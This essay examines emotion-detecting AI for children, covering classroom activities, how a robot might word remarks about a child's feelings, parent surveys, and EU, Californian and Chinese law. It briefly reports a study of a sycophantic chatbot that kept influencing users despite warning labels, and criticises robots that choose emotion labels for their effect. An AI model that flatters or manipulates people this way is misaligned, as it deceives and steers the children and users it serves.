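In Goethe-Institut's *Can a Machine Understand Feelings?*, an activity for ages 8 to 12, children act as the emotion detector, without a computer. They guess an emotion first from a silent performance, then from a voice alone, then from written words alone. Next they hear a sentence such as "I'm ready" in several situations, for example before a race or a medical examination. Finally, one group plays the machine by watching a performance, naming an emotion, listing the clues it used, and saying whether it is very confident, somewhat confident or unsure. The performer then reveals the emotion on the card.

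The last round uses situations with mixed feelings, such as winning a competition that a close friend lost, and the group may choose more than one emotion. In a harder version, children consider whether to lower their confidence when the clues conflict, for example when someone says positive words in an angry voice. This teaches more about doubt than the Australian bar, because the children have to give reasons for their confidence. An easier version for younger children uses four emotions, and the adult explains that each situation can lead to other feelings too.

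The instructions tell adults to call the machine's answer a "prediction", not a "diagnosis", and never to describe a participant's real emotional state. Robot builders could adopt both rules. A robot that tells a child "You look sad" breaks the second. The game's main weakness is that each round ends with a card showing the right answer, which children won't have with real people. The discussion afterwards addresses this by advising children to ask people how they feel and listen to the reply.

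The Czech lesson, for ages 13 to 16, is the only one of the three in which software reads the pupils' own faces. In Nečasová's *Emotion Recognition*, pupils first close their eyes for five seconds and notice how they feel. They then open MorphCast, a detector that runs in a web browser and plots their expression on a circle, with one axis from negative to positive and the other from passive to active. They pull faces to try to reach every part of the circle, check how the program reads their neutral expression, and discuss privacy, manipulation and unfair hiring.

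In the lesson plan, pupils check whether the keywords on the screen match the emotion they meant to show, so the lesson tests the software on posed faces. With a small change, it could test the software against self-report. After the five seconds with their eyes closed, pupils could write down how they feel, look at the screen without posing, and compare the two. They shouldn't have to show anyone what they wrote. The lesson's glossary also needs care, because it says that raised corners of the mouth mean a person is likely to be laughing or happy.

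Nečasová links the lesson to an aim from AI4K12, an American project that drafts guidelines on what schoolchildren should learn about AI. *Big Idea 4 progression chart released* (Touretzky and Gardner-McCune, 2022) announced the chart that covers emotion. For roughly ages 11 to 14, the aim is to describe how computers use different types of cues "to recognize human emotional states". This wording assumes that computers do recognise them, and a pupil could meet the aim by reciting that smiles mean happiness. A better aim would be to describe how computers use cues to guess at emotions, and why the guesses can be wrong. The charts are drafts, and AI4K12 invites comments on them (*Grade Band Progression Charts*).

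### Rewriting "You are sad"

A classroom robot's designer can apply the same caution to single sentences. The following versions claim less and less about the child:

| What the robot says | What the sentence claims | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| "You are sad." | She has the emotion | Only the child |
| "You look sad." | Most people who saw her would call her expression sad | Other people |
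| "The corners of your mouth are turned down." | Her mouth has a certain position | Anyone, or the child with a mirror |
| "The corners of your mouth are turned down. Are you sad?" | The same, with a hint about what it means | Anyone, for the first part |
| "The corners of your mouth are turned down, but that doesn't tell me how you feel. How are you feeling?" | The same, with no claim about the emotion | Anyone, for the first part |
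| "How are you feeling?" | Nothing about her face or her feelings | Nothing to check |

None of them includes "I'm sad too" or "I know how you feel", which would be claims about the robot's own feelings.

Before choosing among these, the designer has to decide whether the robot should speak at all. Suppose a correct "You look sad" does an amount of good B, a wrong one does an amount of harm H, and p is the chance that the label is right. Speaking is worthwhile on average only if

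p × B > (1 − p) × H

At a precision of 27%, the good done by a correct statement (B) has to be at least 2.7 times as large as the harm done by a wrong one (H). At 65%, a little more than half as large is enough. Nobody has measured B or H for children, but a designer who lets the robot speak is assuming that the ratio of B to H is high enough. A question is easier to justify because it can't be false, although it can still be annoying or badly timed.

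If the detector keeps running but the robot says nothing about it, the robot is judging a child who doesn't know it. Picard proposed that computers display their inferences to address this problem. A simpler solution is not to detect emotions, which a robot that helps with reading doesn't need to do. If the school switches the detector on, an adult should explain it beforehand in words a seven-year-old can use, such as "The robot has a camera. It can see your face, but it can't see your feelings."

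The next choice is whether to name the emotion or the cue. "You look sad" is more accurate than "You are sad," but a young child may not notice the difference. Naming the cue, such as a downturned mouth, lets her check the remark and decide for herself what it means, but it also comments on her body. A girl whose mouth turns down at rest would hear about it every day, and a boy with facial paralysis might find such remarks cruel.

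In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), young children imagined AI toys and made rules for them. In 41 of 71 cases, they wanted the toy not to be rude, mean or a bully, and in 27 they wanted it not to hurt people, physically or emotionally. A robot could mention what the child is doing instead of how her face looks. For example, "You've stopped writing" is easy to check, sounds like something a teacher would say, and doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with her.

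Asking a child how she feels is usually better than telling her what the robot detected. However, "Are you sad?" suggests an answer, and a polite child may agree with it. "How are you feeling?" avoids that problem but may be hard for a child who knows few words for feelings. The robot could offer several words or pictures to choose from, always including "something else" and "I don't want to say". If it asks only when the detector outputs "sad", the child may work out that the question means the robot has detected sadness. Asking every child the same question each morning avoids this and doesn't require a detector.

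Showing uncertainty is less useful than it seems. A percentage doesn't help a seven-year-old, and most adults would misread "67% sad" too. "Maybe" and "I might be wrong" are honest, but people can understand a warning and still be influenced just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a chatbot instructed to take the user's side in a discussion of a personal issue. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. That was a different kind of machine and influence, but the adults in the skin-sensor experiment also deferred despite their doubts. So it is safer to leave out a doubtful emotion than to name it with a warning.

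A well-meaning designer might instead choose the label that does the child most good. *On Being Told How We Feel* suggests that future systems could use the effect it found. A robot might tell a child who is nervous before a school play, "You look excited," and this could help. But the robot would be choosing its words for their effect and presenting them as an observation, and a company could use the same technique to keep a bored child playing. Some of the children in *If My Toy Could Talk* wanted their toys to tell the truth.

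When a child says "No, I'm not", the robot should accept it, drop the subject and delete the label rather than argue from her face. This applies even when the software has detected a real cue. The software in *Speejis* (2025) added emojis to voice messages according to the speaker's tone of voice. Two people disagreed with its choices, and when the researchers replayed the recording with one of them, they noticed together that the speaker's voice dropped at the end of sentences. The researchers still concluded that it may sometimes be better to let users say what they mean than to use what the AI correctly recognises. Participants also wanted to know whether the sender or the AI had added an emoji. A robot's records should likewise keep "the child said she was sad" separate from "the software output 'sad'".

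The Robovie experiment showed that some children won't correct a robot, so the robot cannot treat silence as agreement. A child who says "I'm fine" may also be hiding something. The robot should accept her answer and leave it to a teacher who knows her to notice that she hasn't eaten her lunch.

The last choice is whether to tell a parent. In February 2020, McStay and Rosner had a polling company survey 1,000 British parents. In the survey, 48% were uncomfortable with internet-connected toys that process data about children's emotions, and 30% were comfortable. But 43% were comfortable with a wristband that would report the child's emotional state to the parent, and 37% were not. Parents may mind emotion detection less when they receive the results themselves, though the questions also differed in other ways. The survey didn't cover whether a toy should tell the child.

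Of the same parents, 43% thought that such a wearable would help them with parenting, and 42% would not know what to do with the information. These could be entirely different people, though McStay and Rosner call the result an apparent paradox. The questions also didn't mention how unreliable detectors are, so the answers show interest in an idea rather than in a real product. 80% of parents would be concerned about who had access to the data. When McStay and Rosner asked parents to rank ways of learning what a toy collects, parents most often put the packaging first. They can read it before the child has seen the toy and fallen in love with it.

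Parents can misuse a label too. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives at the London School of Economics, warned that a parent might misunderstand a reading of a child's stress. Pamela Pavliscak, a technology researcher, feared that parents who relied on a machine might lose the ability to tell an angry cry from a fussy one. She admitted that she would have been tired enough to buy such a machine when her own child was small. Sending every "sad" label to a parent's phone would also take away the child's choice about whom to tell. Sending a weekly average of the labels is no better if most of them are wrong.

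A possible emergency is harder to handle. In the survey, 54% agreed that toy companies have a duty to alert the authorities if their data suggest that a child is being abused, harming herself or highly distressed. McStay and Rosner warn that emotion detection could raise false alarms or miss real cases where mistakes matter most. Because these dangers are rare, nearly all alerts based on faces alone would be false, and a family might be investigated because a child frowned.

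If a child tells the robot that somebody is hurting her, a responsible adult needs to know, whatever her face looked like. The University of Cambridge researchers who studied Gabbo recommend limiting how far toys encourage children to confide in them. They also advise families to keep such toys in shared rooms and to play alongside the child, so that the family can talk about what the toy says. A school could follow the same advice by placing the robot where a teacher can hear it. The robot should never offer to keep a secret. Before the child starts talking, it should tell her something like, "If you tell me that someone is hurting you, I'll tell your teacher, so that she can help."

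## What the law forbids and requires

In the European Union, a school that lets a robot tell a child "You look sad" is very probably breaking the law, though the child's parents could legally buy the same robot as a toy and use it at home. California and China adopted their own rules in 2026, and China's require some AI services to detect when a user is in distress.

### The robot at school

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for others. Article 5(1)(f) forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's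 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. By early 2026, no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the ban, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The Commission takes "education institutions" to include public and private schools for pupils of any age. Both the company that sells the robot and the school that uses it must comply. A footnote suggests that the ban covers a seller if its technology can infer emotions, so a robot maker could not safely rely on schools to keep the detector switched off. This is awkward for makers of robots built on multimodal language models, which can name an emotion whenever prompted to.

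The Commission does not count detecting a smile as emotion recognition, but it does count concluding from the smile that the person is happy. The robot may therefore tell a child that the corners of her mouth are turned down, but not that she is sad. Saying "You look sad" instead probably doesn't help, because the Commission warns against evading the ban by speaking of attitudes, and it treats finding that someone is showing an angry attitude as emotion recognition. Following the remark about her mouth with "Are you sad?" is risky too, because the robot would be asking after inferring an emotion from her expression, and the ban covers that inference.

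The ban does not cover pain and tiredness, because they count as physical states. A robot that could detect only tiredness could legally tell a child that she looks tired, but one that told her she looks bored would be naming an emotion, even if its camera had recorded the same drooping face.

The Commission interprets the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, which the Act defines as data from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The ban's wording doesn't include this limit, but the Commission takes it from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Faces, gestures, voices, heartbeats and typing patterns are therefore covered, but the content of a written text is not. A school's software may look for sadness in the content of a child's writing, but not in the way she types. Tone of voice is biometric, while a transcript of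 speech is presumably text.

The limit lets schools use the best cue, a child's own words, but it also lets them scan children's essays and messages for signs of emotion, which a child might mind just as much. A court could still decide that the ban covers more than the Commission thinks.

The Commission gives several examples from education:

| Use of software | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| An exam program follows a student's gaze to check for forbidden notes | No |
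| The same program also detects anxiety | Yes |
| A school's software infers pupils' interest and attention | Yes |
| A learner uses a language app that reads emotions, outside any school | No |
| A school requires its pupils to use that app | Yes |
| Software reads trainee actors' emotions in a role play, with no effect on their marks | No |

It interprets the two exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses have to involve certified medical devices, and checking people's general wellbeing does not count as medical, so a school could not use face-reading software to look for depression or stress. A robot that reads out a wellbeing questionnaire and records the answers, as the Cambridge robot did, would be outside the ban because it infers nothing from the child's face or voice.

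"Safety" covers life and health but not property. Even for a medical or safety purpose, the school has to show that the software is strictly necessary, limit how long it uses the software and on whom, and consider less intrusive methods. The school may not use the data for anything else.

The Commission accepts software that assists autistic students or makes education more accessible to blind or deaf students, for example by helping them understand other people's emotions. Smart glasses like those in the Stanford trial, which labelled a parent's expressions for an autistic child, fit this description better than a robot that labels the child's own expressions.

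### The same robot at home

The Act's ban on inferring emotions applies only in workplaces and schools, so it does not cover a toy that a family buys for use at home. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the companies that supply the AI must still comply.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required whoever deploys an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that this must happen at the latest when they first encounter the system. Parents who use a toy privately are not deployers under the Act. If the toy company runs the detector on its own servers, an authority could perhaps treat the company as the deployer, which would then have to inform the child. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, mentions standardised icons as one form of notice, where people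 will recognise them. A five-year-old probably won't, so a spoken explanation would serve her better. The firm also warns that giving notice does not make a banned use lawful, so a school cannot make one lawful by putting up a sign.

The Act classes emotion recognition systems that it does not ban as "high-risk". Their makers will have to manage risks, check training data for bias, keep records, allow for human oversight and state each system's accuracy in its instructions. According to the National Law Review (2026), these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a toy maker does not have to meet them. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the amendment withdrew nothing already in force, so the ban in schools still applies.

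Article 5(1)(b), which also took effect in February 2025, protects children at home too. It forbids AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system is intended to distort their behaviour or has that effect, and if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A toy that detects a child's sadness and then promotes a new accessory exploits her age and may well change what she does, but one unwanted accessory is hardly significant harm. The case would be stronger if the toy used her sadness to keep her talking late every night. The article offers no protection against ordinary errors, because a toy that misreads her mood does not exploit her by doing so.

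### California: workers' moods and talking toys

California's AB 1883 became law on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict their emotional state, or to collect data from their nervous systems. It sets no start date, but California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The ban would therefore start on 1 January 2027.

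The law covers tools that collect employees' communications as well as their biometric data, so an employer may not use AI to judge a worker's mood from her emails. In this respect it is stricter than the EU ban as the Commission reads it, but it is weaker in others. It defines an employee as someone an employer employs, while the Commission includes job applicants. The penalty is at most $500 per violation. The law also lets employers use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", and the wording is too loose to tell whether a safety purpose would excuse reading emotions.

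California's AB 1883 covers school districts as employers, but pupils are not employees. The law would therefore stop a school from using the robot to read a teacher's face, but not a pupil's.

As enacted, SB 867 bans making and selling toys that contain a "companion chatbot", an AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations (CalMatters, *SB 867*, 2026). The law defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. An earlier version set the limit at 18. The law has no start date of its own, so under the general rule it should also apply from 1 January 2027. It expires on 1 January 2031.

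SB 867 does not address emotion detection. A toy with a camera, a face classifier and the template "You look ___" would remain legal because it has no chatbot. A soft toy that chats like Gabbo would be illegal even if it was not designed to detect feelings. A teaching robot might also remain legal if its makers did not design or market it for play.

The bill's supporters worried about what the toys tell children and about releasing them before anyone knows their effects. Children Now (2026), the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, argues in a fact sheet that existing safety rules are outdated and that companies should not use children as experimental subjects for new products. In *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), the Reason Foundation shares the aim of protecting minors but calls the ban overly broad. It argues that the ban would deny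 children potentially beneficial technology and discourage innovation, investment and collaboration in the industry.

Another objection is that a pause stops research as well as harm, because researchers need such toys to study their long-term effects on children. The law bans making the toys as well as selling them. Its definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots used only for "internal research". That exclusion may protect laboratory tests, but it might not cover a study in which children take the toys home.

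Supporters could reply that the law does not ban owning or using a toy, so researchers can study those that families already have, and that they can work in other states and countries. This is only a partial answer, because existing toys will soon be out of date and the toys most worth testing are the safer ones that companies have yet to build. The new section also doesn't commission studies or set conditions for the toys' return, so the ban will lapse in 2031 unless legislators act. An exception for studies approved by an ethics committee would have answered most of the objection at little risk to children.

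### China: a duty to notice distress

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services offered to the public that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude learning and education services without such interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The rules therefore cover a toy that acts as a child's friend but not a classroom robot that only helps with reading.

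Article 13 requires providers to promptly identify safety risks to users. If a provider finds that a user is showing extreme emotional swings, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of a life-threatening crisis, such as attempted self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The full text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also requires safety assessments to cover the identification of users' extreme states. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use these services, and providers may not offer virtual relatives or partners to any minor.

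Whether China's rules on anthropomorphic AI require providers to judge users' emotions depends on how literally one reads them. The December 2025 draft required providers to be able to identify users' states (King & Wood Mallesons, *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, 2026). The final version dropped that sentence, and most of the duties begin only when a provider "discovers" something. A provider might argue that it discovered nothing because it never looked, but it would then struggle to complete the safety assessment. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported that the rules require platforms to detect emotional distress. In practice, providers have to watch for extreme emotional states, but they have no duty to notice that a child is a little sad.

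Even this limited duty will produce many false alarms, because crises are rare. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 100,000 conversations involve a real crisis, and that the software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 90 real crises and 999 other conversations, so about 11 of every 12 flags are wrong. Article 13 reduces the problem by requiring a call to the guardian only when the danger is clear. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in such cases, but AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that regulators replaced this with a softer duty to take the necessary measures.

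A company can also avoid the duty by no longer offering emotional interaction. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that China's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down their user-created characters around the date the rules took effect. Doubao's makers sent users to a companion app whose mode for minors offers only four characters, all tutors.

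The Chinese duty and the European ban seldom conflict, though they look like opposites. The European ban covers inferring emotions from faces, voices and bodies in schools and workplaces, while the Chinese rules mostly concern private conversations and do not prescribe a method of detection. A toy company could comply with both by looking for signs of danger only in children's words.

The conflict is sharper in California, where AB 1883 forbids employers to use AI to work out how their staff feel, including from written messages. An employer there that gave its staff a wellbeing chatbot and had it check their messages for despair might break the law by doing what China requires of companion apps. Yet an earlier Californian law requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, so they must be able to recognise a plain statement of danger.

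### Accuracy, privacy and power

The AI Act gives two reasons for the ban in schools and workplaces. The first is scientific doubt. The Act's preamble lists the limited reliability of emotion detectors, their lack of specificity and the difficulty of applying them beyond the people and settings in which developers tested them. The European Commission's guidelines cite the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues, which raised the same problems. The second reason is that emotion recognition intrudes on people, and workers and pupils are in a weak position to resist it.

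The details of the ban suggest that the second reason matters more. By the Commission's reading, a call centre may use voice software to track anger in its customers but not in its employees. The software and its mistakes could be the same in both cases, but the employer has power over its staff. Doubts about accuracy don't explain the medical exception either, since errors are at least as serious in medicine.

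A better detector would therefore weaken only part of the case for the ban. To resolve the scientific doubts, it would have to more closely match what children say they feel, since closer agreement with onlookers would not be enough. A detector that did this would be more intrusive, because a child could no longer keep her sadness to herself.

The main argument for AB 1883 is privacy. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg sees it as a response to fears that workplace AI will reach too far into employees' private information. The news site HRKatha reports that legislators also debated how to ban "unreliable" emotion detection, but the law they passed makes no exception for reliable tools. The case for SB 867 doesn't depend on privacy or unreliability, since a toy that read feelings perfectly could still give a child dangerous advice or make the child dependent on it. Evidence that such toys don't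 harm children would weaken that case.

China's rules assume that software can recognise a crisis. Better accuracy would strengthen the case for them, because fewer families would get a mistaken call. But to find the few crises, the provider would still have to monitor every conversation, including those in which a child tells her toy something she has chosen not to tell her parents.
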